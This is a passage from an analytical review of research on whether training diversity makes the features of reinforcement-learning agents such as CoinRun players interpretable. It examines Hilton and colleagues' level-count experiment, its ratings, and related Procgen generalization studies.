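The original wording of the hypothesis treats each level of abstraction separately, which implies that CoinRun's diverse object layouts should produce interpretable object features even if the graphics are monotonous. This was false for gradient-based visualization. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a lack of diversity at a low level of abstraction can harm interpretation at every level, perhaps because the method has to work back to the pixels through the earlier layers. If those layers rely on memorized colour shortcuts, visualizing a coin detector above them will produce a meaningless image even if the detector works well.

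This refinement seems right, but it may reflect the method of interpretation more than the features. Dataset examples come only from the game's own screens, so the early layers don't cause the same trouble with them. As originally worded, the hypothesis would pass a test that used dataset examples and fail one that used generated images. A test of the hypothesis therefore has to specify the method of interpretation as well as the network design.

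The other refinement is that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires. Hilton and colleagues infer this from the procedural sprites, which made the graphics more varied but didn't improve the feature visualizations. If simple shortcuts still distinguish the new sprites well enough to win, the extra variety won't lead the network to develop better visual features.

This is plausible, and Hilton and colleagues partly anticipated it by saying that interpretable features must be relevant to the task. But it lets a defender dismiss added variety as the wrong kind, which makes the hypothesis even harder to refute than the vague term "level of abstraction" already made it. If the only evidence that the variety was the wrong kind is that the features are unreadable, the argument is circular.

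Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring the relevant diversity without looking at the features. They could train an agent on some of the generated sprites and test it on others. If it did badly on the new ones, its visual features would not be general, which would be consistent with the hypothesis. If it did well but its low-level features were still unreadable, that would count against the "if" half. They could also check whether a very small network that sees only a few pixels at a time can tell the sprites apart. If it can, the task still permits shortcuts. Hilton and colleagues report neither measurement, so we can't tell from their sprite experiment whether the hypothesis is false or the sprites weren't varied enough.

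### Non-diverse and non-robust features

The buzzsaw signals that survived the editing test may be non-diverse features, which are hard to interpret and associated with a lack of variety in training. If such features persist even when training is diverse, current techniques could miss important parts of more capable models. Hilton and colleagues also ask whether these features are related to the "non-robust features" that other researchers have proposed to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network err.

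*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines non-robust features as patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle, and therefore incomprehensible to people. In one experiment, the researchers altered images slightly so that a network took them for a different class, then labelled them with that class. The labels looked wrong to people. But what a new network learned from these images carried over to ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

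Non-robust features only partly resemble non-diverse features. They help on new images of the same kind, whereas a piece of background that an agent has memorized from 100 levels doesn't help on a new level. The pixel shortcuts in the well-trained CoinRun agent resemble non-robust features more closely, since they work on almost every level but fail on images that the game would never produce.

If networks trained on large photograph collections rely on predictive features that people can't read, then generality within the training distribution is not enough for interpretability, which is a problem for the "if" half of the hypothesis. A defender could answer that even ImageNet lacks diversity at some levels of abstraction, a possibility that Hilton and colleagues raise. The features may also be easier to understand than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes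 non-robust features that are entangled with meaningful patterns from those that respond to unrelated artifacts in a dataset. A few pixels from the rim of a buzzsaw, which make sense once one knows what object they come from, would belong to the first group, and a memorized patch of wallpaper to the second.

However, an agent may be easy to fool for reasons other than non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. So an experimenter couldn't count an agent's non-diverse features just by measuring how easily small changes to the screen mislead it.

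Another proposed cause of adversarial vulnerability is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. An attacker can change many overlapping features slightly, and the small effects add up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks. They also found signs of this in ResNet18, an image classifier, where sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this to indicate less overlap, though they have no direct measure of superposition in a real network.

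Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied which features adversarial training removes. He gave toy networks 100 features, 70 weak and 30 strong, to represent with 20 hidden units. At every setting he tried, adversarial training removed exactly the weak ones. This is less surprising given that the strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones, and the attack could change the input by several times a weak feature's whole signal. Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition makes real models easier to interpret.

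If superposition is a major cause of uninterpretable features, a network's interpretability depends on more than the diversity of its training. Adversarial training could then make an agent's features easier to interpret without adding training levels. The attempt on CoinRun showed no sign of this, but it was too brief to be strong evidence.

### Searching only among realistic screens

If generated images fail because they look too unlike the game, one remedy is to search only among images that resemble it. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) did this for 50 Atari games and a driving simulator, after finding that common visualization techniques often worked poorly on agents. The researchers trained a generative model, a network that produces plausible screens, and fed its output to the agent.

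In the slides *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Lee Sharkey, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues extended the idea to whole sequences of CoinRun play. Their agent has a memory, so a single image can't show what it is doing. It can also use the game as a kind of memory, since its earlier moves determine what it sees now. Gradients can't pass through the game's code, so they trained a second network to imitate the game. They could then adjust the starting point of a simulated sequence until the agent's value estimate rose or fell, the agent took chosen actions, or a chosen unit in its memory became highly active.

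*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and unsigned draft, contains the written results for what appears to be the same method. Even with realistic sequences, most single units in the agent's memory were hard to interpret, but directions that combined several units looked more meaningful. When the experimenters replaced the buzzsaw direction with the direction for boxes, which are safe to land on, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The draft gives no figures for this result, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

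These results are evidence against the idea that unrealistic images were the only obstacle. They provide little evidence about diversity, because the experimenters didn't compare agents trained with different amounts of it. The experimenters also made the backgrounds black so the game would be easier to imitate, which removed scenery that an overfitted agent might have memorized. Like dataset examples, realistic sequences can't separate an object from whatever regularly appears with it.

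More recent work on game agents has mostly used other methods. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent on the Procgen version of CoinRun, using heat maps of the parts of the screen that influence them. These maps don't show what a unit represents. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) builds an interpretable feature extractor into Atari agents, so any interpretability comes partly from the design rather than from the training levels.

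*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to what a test of the hypothesis needs. It applies a sparse autoencoder to an agent that sorts shapes into buckets, and checks the resulting features against human-defined concepts, such as the chosen shape or bucket. Features score well only if they pick out a concept precisely and together cover many of the decisions where it applies. This is more objective than judging whether a set of image patches looks coherent. However, the autoencoder is also trained to predict the agent's actions, which may favour features that match concepts about actions. Checking features from CoinRun agents against a list of object concepts could show whether layers other than 2b represent objects in forms that image patches fail to reveal.

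## The experiment that varied the number of training levels

To test the diversity hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 or 100,000 levels and compared how interpretable their features were. They trained two agents for each number of levels, for 14 in all.

For each agent, they extracted eight features by factorizing the attributions for the value estimate, as they had for the original agent. Two researchers then rated the features independently, without being told how many levels each agent had trained on. They judged how consistently each feature focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. For example, background objects should not affect the value.

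Hilton and colleagues also measured how well each agent played, using 10,000 random draws from its training levels and 10,000 from the full supply of levels. Levels could repeat, so an agent with 100 training levels played each of them about 100 times. With 10,000 attempts, the random error in a success rate is at most about half a percentage point. The evidence on interpretability is much more limited, since it consists of two people's opinions of 112 features.

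### The agent that memorized its levels

The two agents trained on 100 levels completed 99.96% and 99.97% of their attempts at those levels, but only 62% and 64% of their attempts at unseen ones. Hilton and colleagues examined an agent of this kind and found that its value estimate rose smoothly during a level. They concluded that it had probably memorized the number of time steps until the end. The features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects.

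On a level that the agent has memorized, its value estimate should rise smoothly. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in T steps, the correct value is 0.999^T, which is about 0.82 with 200 steps to go and grows by about 0.1% with every step. On an unfamiliar level, T is uncertain, so the estimate has to change whenever something informative comes into view.

The network has no memory and no clock, so it must use the current screen to work out how far it has come. Scenery helps because, with only 100 levels, a particular background object may be enough to identify the level and the agent's position in it. The background features therefore work well on the training levels, even though they are useless on new ones. The diversity hypothesis describes this mechanism.

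However, the agent may also have had object detectors that the method missed. It failed only three or four times in 10,000 attempts at its training levels, so a buzzsaw on the screen was hardly bad news. A search for features that affect the value could easily pass over a buzzsaw detector, even if the agent relied on it to decide when to jump. (The agents with 100,000 training levels failed about 15 times as often on their own levels, which gave their value functions more reason to take account of hazards.)

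The value estimate doesn't choose the agent's actions, so the value function and the policy can diverge, as jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. In this experiment, success on unseen levels measures the policy, while the interpretability ratings cover the features that most affect the value estimate. An agent that completes over 60% of unseen levels has presumably learned something general about how to play, even if its value function has mostly memorized scenery.

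Hilton and colleagues' attribution method works for any output of the network, so researchers could repeat the ratings with features chosen by their effect on the probability of jumping. Without that comparison, the experiment provides good evidence about the value function's features but only suggestive evidence about the features that influence the agent's actions.

### What the experiment found

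The table gives averages of the individual results that Hilton and colleagues published. The generalization gap is success on training levels minus success on unseen levels, in percentage points.

| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Generalization gap | Mean interpretability rating | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 37.0 | 20.0% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 32.5 | 12.8% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
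| 1,000 | 74.2% | 25.5 | 14.4% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 9.4 | 35.0% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 1.9 | 68.1% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 0.8 | 84.7% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 0.2 | 83.8% | 70% and 96.25% |

Hilton and colleagues label the ratings as the percentage of features that are interpretable, but the ratings can't be simple counts. Yes-or-no verdicts on eight features would make every rating a multiple of 12.5%. The published ratings are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that the researchers scored each feature out of ten and averaged the scores. A rating of 20% may therefore mean that one or two features were clear, or that all eight made a little sense.

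The overall result favours the diversity hypothesis. The raters mostly couldn't interpret the features of agents trained on at most 1,000 levels, but they mostly could interpret those of agents trained on at least 10,000.

The clearer features don't seem to come from agents being better at their training levels. Training on more levels can improve performance even on the training levels themselves, as it did in many Procgen games. In this experiment, average success on training levels fell slightly, from 99.97% with 100 levels to 99.47% with 100,000. But all the agents were so close to perfect that an improvement in skill could hardly have shown up in their success rates.

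### Interpretability lagged behind success

Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points, but interpretability improved little or not at all. The average interpretability rating fell from 20.0% to 14.4%, though this fall means little because it depends on one rating of 52.5%. Without that rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9.2%, and interpretability would rise slightly over this range.

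Most of the gain in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, and about 70% of that gain came above 3,000, where agents already completed 90% of unseen levels. So an agent can generalize fairly well while the features its value function relies on remain hard to interpret. This is a problem for a simple version of Hilton and colleagues' explanation, in which each improvement in generalization makes the features correspondingly easier to interpret.

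One possible reason for the lag is that the generator produces easy levels as well as hard ones, and an agent may finish many of them by running right and jumping at roughly the right moments. To complete nearly all levels, an agent must reliably tell hazards apart in any arrangement, which may require general object detectors.

The failure rates fit this explanation. The failure rate on unseen levels fell only from 37.0% to 25.8% as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000. It then fell tenfold, to 2.5%, between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, where interpretability rose most. Whether interpretability lags behind generalization therefore depends partly on whether one measures generalization by the levels an agent completes or by the share of its failures that extra training levels eliminate. Breaking down the test results by difficulty would help to test this explanation. If it is right,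 interpretability should follow success on the hardest levels more closely than overall success.

Alternatively, the agents trained on 1,000 levels may already have had some general features alongside the memorized ones. The method selects the features with the most influence on the value estimate, and features for memorized scenery may have outranked the object detectors until there were too many levels to memorize. In that case, interpretable features would have developed earlier than the ratings indicate. Researchers could check this by testing the same agents on unseen levels, where memorized scenery is no help, and seeing which features are active when the agent avoids a hazard.

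Hilton and colleagues ask whether generalization measures could predict how diverse training must be to produce interpretable features. In this experiment, the average rating was 35% when the generalization gap was about nine points, 68% when it was about two and around 84% when it was below one. A plausible rule of thumb for CoinRun is that features will be uninterpretable until the gap has almost closed. The number of levels needed to close it probably varies a lot between games. In RandomMazes, another procedurally generated game, Cobbe and colleagues still found a sizeable gap with 20,000 training levels.

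These results are compatible with generalization causing interpretable features, but they don't establish it, because no agent generalized well without training on many levels.

It is also unclear whether interpretability levelled off after 30,000 levels. The two researchers' combined average was almost the same at 30,000 and 100,000 levels, but one researcher's average rating rose from 82.5% to 93.75% while the other's fell from 86.9% to 73.75%. Hilton and colleagues leave open whether some hard-to-read features remain even with abundant diversity. The ratings below 100% might mean that they do, or only that the raters seldom gave full marks.

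### How far the ratings can be trusted

The two researchers often disagreed, and their ratings of the same agent differed by 17 percentage points on average. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a rating of 52.5% and the other 8.75%. For one of the agents trained on 10,000 levels, they gave 90% and 56.25%.

The two raters disagreed about which of the two agents was more interpretable at 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 levels, so one was not simply more generous than the other. The ratings are therefore too coarse to distinguish agents with similar training, and the exact shape of the curve in this middle range is uncertain.

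The broad contrast between many and few training levels is much more secure. All 12 ratings of agents with 10,000 or more levels were higher than all 12 ratings of agents with 1,000 or fewer. The margin is small only because one rating in the low group was 52.5%; the next highest was 22.5%. If the number of levels made no difference, the six agents with the most levels would have a 1 in 924 chance of being the six best-rated of these 12. That calculation is too favourable to the hypothesis, because it leaves out the agents with 3,000 levels and uses dividing lines chosen after seeing the data. Even so, random disagreement between raters is not a good explanation of the result.

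Bias is a more serious concern than noise, and Hilton and colleagues admit two sources of it. First, raters could get clues about the number of training levels from the display, which included a graph of the value estimate. This graph tends to be smoother when the agent has memorized its levels. A rater who noticed this and knew what the hypothesis predicted could have unintentionally rated agents with smooth graphs more harshly.

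They also stopped the evaluations, which were tedious, once they thought the trend was clear. Stopping then tends to exaggerate a trend, because further ratings might have weakened it. Hilton and colleagues therefore describe the results as "primarily illustrative". Neither flaw seems enough by itself to turn a flat line into a rise from about 14% to about 84%, but they could well have made the rise look steeper or the groups more distinct than they are.

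### What the raters counted as interpretable

The scoring criteria create a different problem, which more careful blinding wouldn't fix. Raters were supposed to mark a feature down if it gave importance to background objects. An agent that has memorized its levels relies on those objects, which is part of why it does badly on new levels. The interpretability score therefore partly measures generalization, so the two were bound to be correlated to some extent.

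Suppose an agent trained on 100 levels passes a particular cloud just before the coin on one of them, and a feature detects that cloud and raises the value. A person who knew that level could explain what the feature detects and why it affects the value, so in that sense the feature is quite interpretable. The criteria would still count against it, because clouds have nothing to do with the rules of CoinRun.

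The criteria may be right for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether an agent understands the game has good reason to be dissatisfied with a feature that detects clouds. But for the diversity hypothesis, it matters whether features are unreadable or just irrelevant to the game, because the hypothesis would be much less interesting if it meant only that agents trained on few levels learn irrelevant features.

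The published results combine the two criteria into one score for each agent and rater, so they don't show how much of the trend comes from each criterion. One researcher gave a 100-level agent 52.5% and the other gave it 8.75%, possibly because they weighed the criteria differently. In a repeat of the experiment, raters should score separately whether each feature consistently responds to something that people can name and whether that thing ought to matter in the game. If only the second score rose with the number of levels, most of the support for the hypothesis would disappear.

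Hilton and colleagues call the rating process subjective and noisy, but say this may be unavoidable. Hazard detectors, at least, can be checked without ratings, because the editing test counts collisions.

### One kind of diversity

The experiment varied only the number of levels, not the graphics or the rules. The results are therefore evidence about features for objects, but they do not directly support the qualifier "at a given level of abstraction".

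Agents trained on fewer levels also repeat each level more often. For the same total number of attempts, an agent with 100 levels plays each one 1,000 times as often as an agent with 100,000. This repetition might itself reduce interpretability, by giving the network time to replace general features with memorized ones that predict the reward slightly better. Researchers could test this by training agents on few levels and rating how interpretable their features are at several points during training. If the features were interpretable early on and then became less so, lack of variety alone would not explain the result, although it would still have made memorization possible.

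All 14 agents also had the same simplified network design. An agent trained on few levels might have its clearest features outside layer 2b, where the raters would not have seen them. Hilton and colleagues leave open how the choice of task or learning algorithm affects interpretable features, and whether the hypothesis holds outside this setting.

### Attempts to measure or repeat the result

No published replication of the experiment appears to exist as of October 2026. The project that sounds closest to one is Jorge Orbay's "Quantifying Interpretability of Models Trained on Coinrun", from 2020. He did it in an OpenAI program that supported people from underrepresented groups in studying deep learning, with Karl Cobbe, one of CoinRun's creators, listed as his mentor. Orbay's write-up does not seem to be publicly available, and only the title, the mentor and a one-clause description can be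 confirmed, so the project can't be used as evidence for or against the hypothesis. Hilton and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgments, among many people who helped with discussions, feedback or follow-up work, but don't say what he contributed.

Other researchers have used the same game or tools to study different questions. jbkjr and Langosco trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin appeared in a random place, which is another way to vary diversity. They counted how often each agent ignored the coin, but they did not rate the agents' features. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* compares learning algorithms rather than numbers of levels. *200 COP in MI* recommends CoinRun as a promising place to start, but the problem it proposes is predicting when an agent will pursue the wrong goal.

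Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, comes closer to the link between generalization and interpretability. He trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward from pairs of successive screens. Although the networks made only small errors on test data, interpretability tools showed that they didn't adequately represent relevant features such as the coin and the character. The tools also didn't make clear what the networks were computing instead. The networks badly mispredicted the reward in tests on unusual screens, which included screens where Filan had moved the coin, removed it or replaced it with an enemy.

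This is some evidence that a network can do well on new examples of a familiar kind without having interpretable features. It's a poor test of the diversity hypothesis, though, because the event that earns the reward hardly varies. The character always touches the coin at the far right of a level, so a network can predict the reward from cues that accompany the coin there. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably say that the training data lacked the kind of diversity that matters. The networks also only predicted rewards rather than playing the game, so their features may differ from an agent's.

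Extending the experiment to other games may require a different network. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* used a five-layer network modelled on the CoinRun one for Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects keys to open locks. The network learned to play only with unlimited levels, whereas the larger IMPALA network can learn with the usual 200 to 500. A version of the small network trained on few Heist levels would be hard to interpret simply because it hadn't learned the game.

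Repeating the original experiment would be much easier. Hilton and colleagues published the weights of the agents trained on different numbers of levels, along with the displays that the raters used, so new raters could score the same features without anyone training a network. This time, researchers could hide the value graphs and separate the two criteria. The published weights also include agents for all 16 Procgen games, which researchers could use to start checking whether the feature-extraction method works elsewhere.

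Training new agents would take somewhat more effort. The code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues released is still public, but it is no longer updated and depends on TensorFlow 1.12, an outdated version of a machine learning library, so someone would first have to get it running or rewrite parts of it. Training more than two agents for each number of levels would be particularly useful between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, where interpretability changed most and the raters disagreed about which agents were clearer.

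## What generalization studies in CoinRun and Procgen establish

The evidence that diversity improves generalization is much stronger than the evidence that it produces interpretable features. Researchers have tested the effect on generalization in many games and with several kinds of network. This work also suggests that features chosen for their effect on the value estimate, as in Hilton and colleagues' experiment, are especially likely to reflect memorization.

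### How many levels CoinRun takes

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine CoinRun agents for 256 million time steps each, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time, for each of two network designs, IMPALA and Nature-CNN. Nature-CNN is a smaller network with three convolutional layers that researchers often use for Atari games. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

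| Number of training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, unseen levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
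| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Nature-CNN and IMPALA both did better on unseen levels every time the training set grew. Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. That is true of Nature-CNN, which still had a gap of about 12 percentage points between training and test performance at 4,000 levels, but IMPALA's gap was already below two points at 4,000 levels and had almost vanished by 16,000.

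How much training diversity is enough depends on the network. IMPALA completed about 90% of unseen levels after training on 2,000 levels, while Nature-CNN needed unlimited levels to match that. The diversity hypothesis requires a training distribution that is "diverse enough" without specifying the network, but that threshold can't depend on the game alone.

The success rates also make agents with few training levels look more skilled than they are. To set a zero point for Procgen scores, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that couldn't see the screen. In the Procgen version of CoinRun, this zero point corresponds to completing half the levels. Keshari (2026) found in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that random actions complete about a third of levels on the easy setting.

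If a blind agent does about as well in the original game, the 63% that Hilton and colleagues' agents achieved after training on 100 levels was not far above blind play, and their 74% after training on 1,000 levels was only about halfway between blind play and a perfect score. That would support the explanation that interpretability lagged behind success because many levels are easy.

### How much the games differ

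Agents can need many more training levels to generalize in other games than in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained an IMPALA network with memory on RandomMazes. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap didn't close completely until about 128,000 training mazes.

CoinRun-Platforms is a harder variant in which the agent has to explore a larger level to collect several coins. As the training set grew from 100 to 1,600 levels, the agents' average score on training levels fell from 14.0 to 10.4, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600 levels. Their score on unseen levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. Plausibly, the agents first lost the ability to memorize their levels and then gained skills that worked on all of them.

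For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in each of the 16 games, for 200 million time steps each. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

Training on more levels often improved performance even on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that, besides the implicit curriculum, diversity helps by making exploration easier. An agent trained on only one difficult level may never reach the reward by chance, and so has nothing to learn from. They picked one such level in each of eight games, including CoinRun, and agents with standard training earned no reward in 200 million steps.

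Another experiment removed most of the diversity by making agents play a fixed sequence of levels. An agent always began at the first level and moved on only when it succeeded, so it rarely got beyond the twentieth. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Keshari's results for Heist show the same contrast with 200 training levels. After 8 million steps, the agents scored no better than random play on unseen levels, and training them to 25 million steps didn't improve that score. By then they scored 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54. Keshari, an independent researcher, trained on a small budget, so longer training or a better algorithm might change the result. The result still shows that a rising training score can come entirely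 from knowledge of particular levels.

Training many agents for each game takes a lot of compute, so Cobbe and colleagues recommend a standard training set of 500 levels, or 200 on the easy setting. Some recent work still follows this convention. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on the first 200 levels of each game and tests them on all levels, while *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses 200 levels to train a model of the game. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also uses 200 levels, but reports scores on those same levels. Because these experiments keep the number of levels fixed, they can compare training methods but can't show the effect of more diversity.

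### Succeeding without general features

A network can score well on its training levels while ignoring the objects that matter. For example, in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with rewards for moving forward. They then made heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agents' actions. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character advances, so they indicate how far it has come.

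Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the target score on the training levels. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised scores on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains are probably real but not large. The agents could still use the clouds and textures as shortcuts.

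They also built a simple mathematical version of the problem. Let s be the true state of the game, a list of 100 numbers, and let Ps be the best action. The agent sees s in two encodings. The first is the same on every level, while the second scrambles s into 1,000 numbers in a way that is different for each level. On a single level, the agent can decode s from either encoding, so it can choose the action

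a = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps

where α is the weight it gives to the general encoding. Every value of α works perfectly on that level, so success there doesn't favour the general encoding. On a new level, the agent decodes the second part wrongly, and only α = 1 still works.

Training on more levels removes this freedom. For each number in the action, the agent has 1,000 weights to apply to the scrambled encoding, and every training level adds 100 equations that the weights must satisfy. With up to 10 levels, the agent can generally find weights that satisfy every equation. From 11 levels on, the only perfect solution is generally to ignore the scrambled encoding. Real networks have no such sharp threshold, but the diversity hypothesis uses the same reasoning to explain why networks learn general features when there are too many levels to memorize.

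The example also shows the limits of that explanation. The general encoding can itself be an arbitrary mixture of the 100 numbers in s. Training on more levels would force the agent to use that encoding, but wouldn't make any single number easier to interpret. Something else must explain why general features in CoinRun were mostly readable. One possibility is that convolutional layers start from small patches of the screen, which makes objects natural for them to detect.

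### Why a value function needs to know the level

Shortcuts are particularly useful for estimating value. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that estimating value accurately requires more information than choosing a good action. They compare two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game whose only reward, worth 10, comes at the end. The levels begin with the same layout but different backgrounds, and the correct action in both is to move right. But an agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50.

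With a discount factor of 0.999, the two opening screens have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. The rest of each level is out of sight, so the network can't determine the correct value from general features of the layout. It can get both right only by memorizing which background belongs to the short level and which to the long one.

The same problem arises in CoinRun. If the coin is worth 1, differences in length alone can give similar opening screens values anywhere from 0.61 to 0.95. An agent that completes nearly all its training levels can expect to succeed, so its value function mainly has to predict how long that will take. This fits Hilton and colleagues' conclusion that the value function of an agent trained on 100 levels had probably memorized the number of steps remaining.

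Raileanu and Fergus found the same sign of memorization in Ninja. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, using one network for both policy and value. The value estimate rose almost linearly during a level for agents trained on 200 levels, but not for agents trained on 10,000.

They also trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels of several games. Agents trained on more levels did better on unseen levels, but their value estimates on training levels were less accurate. Training on more levels could cause both effects independently, so this doesn't prove that accurate value estimates harm generalization.

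Their experiments with separate networks are better evidence. One network estimated the value, while another chose actions and learned to predict each action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would usually do. Advantages depend less than values on how much of the level remains. On four games, this design did better on unseen levels than one whose policy network predicted the value instead. Across all 16 games, with 200 training levels each, the design's average score was 31% higher than PPO's on training levels and 62% higher on unseen ones.

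The value network in this design still appeared to memorize level lengths, but this no longer harmed the policy. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge having no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps. Still, the results show that an agent's policy can generalize well while its value function relies on facts about particular levels.

### What separate policy and value networks encode

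Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difference inside the networks. The actor is the part of an agent that produces the policy, and the critic produces the value. The researchers trained agents on Procgen with shared and separate networks for these parts, then estimated the mutual information between the activations and four quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

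The table shows how each measure changed for PPO agents when the policy and the value function each had their own network.

| Information in the activations about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

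The value network contained more information about which level the agent was in than the shared network did, and the policy network contained less. Garcin and colleagues found the same kind of specialization with two other training algorithms.

The policy network also gained information about the value, even though it no longer had to predict it. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the agent's experience. Value estimates influence which actions training reinforces, and with separate networks they led the agent to situations where the screen contained more information about the value. The policy network didn't extract a noticeably larger share of that information.

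They also give an upper limit on the generalization gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, I is the policy network's information about which level it is in, and D is twice the largest possible value. If the coin in CoinRun is worth 1, D is 2. A network that can identify every training level has the maximum I, which is ln n. If we ignore the discount, the formula then allows a gap of up to 61 percentage points with 100 levels, but only 3 with 100,000. So a network with enough training levels must generalize well even if it can recognize them all.

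Hilton and colleagues selected features by their effect on the value function, so their method may have missed object detectors in agents trained on few levels. The difference between policy and value networks strengthens this concern. The ratings may therefore underestimate how interpretable those agents are and exaggerate how much diversity helps. The hypothesis could be true of value functions but much weaker for policies.

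Researchers could test this in agents with separate policy and value networks. Both networks learn from the same levels, so raters could compare their features with training diversity held constant. If the policy network's features were interpretable and the value network's were not, diversity alone couldn't explain the difference. Interpretability would also depend on what each network has to predict. Garcin and colleagues have released their trained models, so this test wouldn't require training new agents.

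### Better generalization from the same levels

These studies support the idea that training diversity improves generalization, but none measured whether people can interpret the features. Song and colleagues' heat maps show where an agent gets its information but not what its units represent. Garcin and colleagues' measures show how much a network encodes about particular levels, but a network could encode very little about them and still be impossible to interpret. High success on unseen levels also doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal, since an agent can complete new levels from the same generator and still ignore a coin that appears somewhere unusual.

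The studies do, however, show ways to improve generalization without adding training levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels generalized better with weight penalties, dropout (randomly switching off units), data augmentation with coloured rectangles, or batch normalization (rescaling activations during training). Combining batch normalization with weight penalties and augmentation helped only slightly more than using one method alone. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these.

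The choice of network also matters. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger versions of the IMPALA network generalized better from 500 levels in Procgen. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designed for classifying images, on 100 CoinRun levels. Nearly all got a perfect 10 on their training levels, but their scores on unseen levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5, and the large networks didn't consistently do better. This is some evidence that size alone can't replace diversity, at least for networks of these sizes.

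None of these studies had people rate the features of agents trained on the same levels with and without regularization (methods that discourage overfitting). That experiment would help show whether diversity makes features clearer by improving generalization or for some other reason.

The choice of method would affect what the experiment could prove. Random actions put the agent in unfamiliar positions, so they add diversity even when the levels stay the same. Dropout may encourage a network to spread information over many units, which could make single units harder to read even if the network generalizes better. Weight penalties affect features directly. A change would therefore be more convincing if it appeared with several methods.

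Data augmentation would be especially useful for testing what makes features readable. Garcin and colleagues found that it improved scores on both training and unseen levels for all three algorithms they tested, but barely changed how much the networks encoded about particular levels. Augmented agents should therefore have more readable features if readability depends on general skill, but may not if it depends on discarding information about particular levels.

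The number of training levels also has to be chosen carefully. In the CoinRun experiment, agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of unseen ones, but their average interpretability rating was only 35%. Ratings therefore have ample room to rise, and the success rate is already close to the range where features became interpretable. With 500 levels, regularized agents might still generalize too poorly to have clear features, so a negative result would mean little. Raters should also see features selected by their effect on the agent's actions, because a method could improve the policy while the value function still memorizes the training levels.

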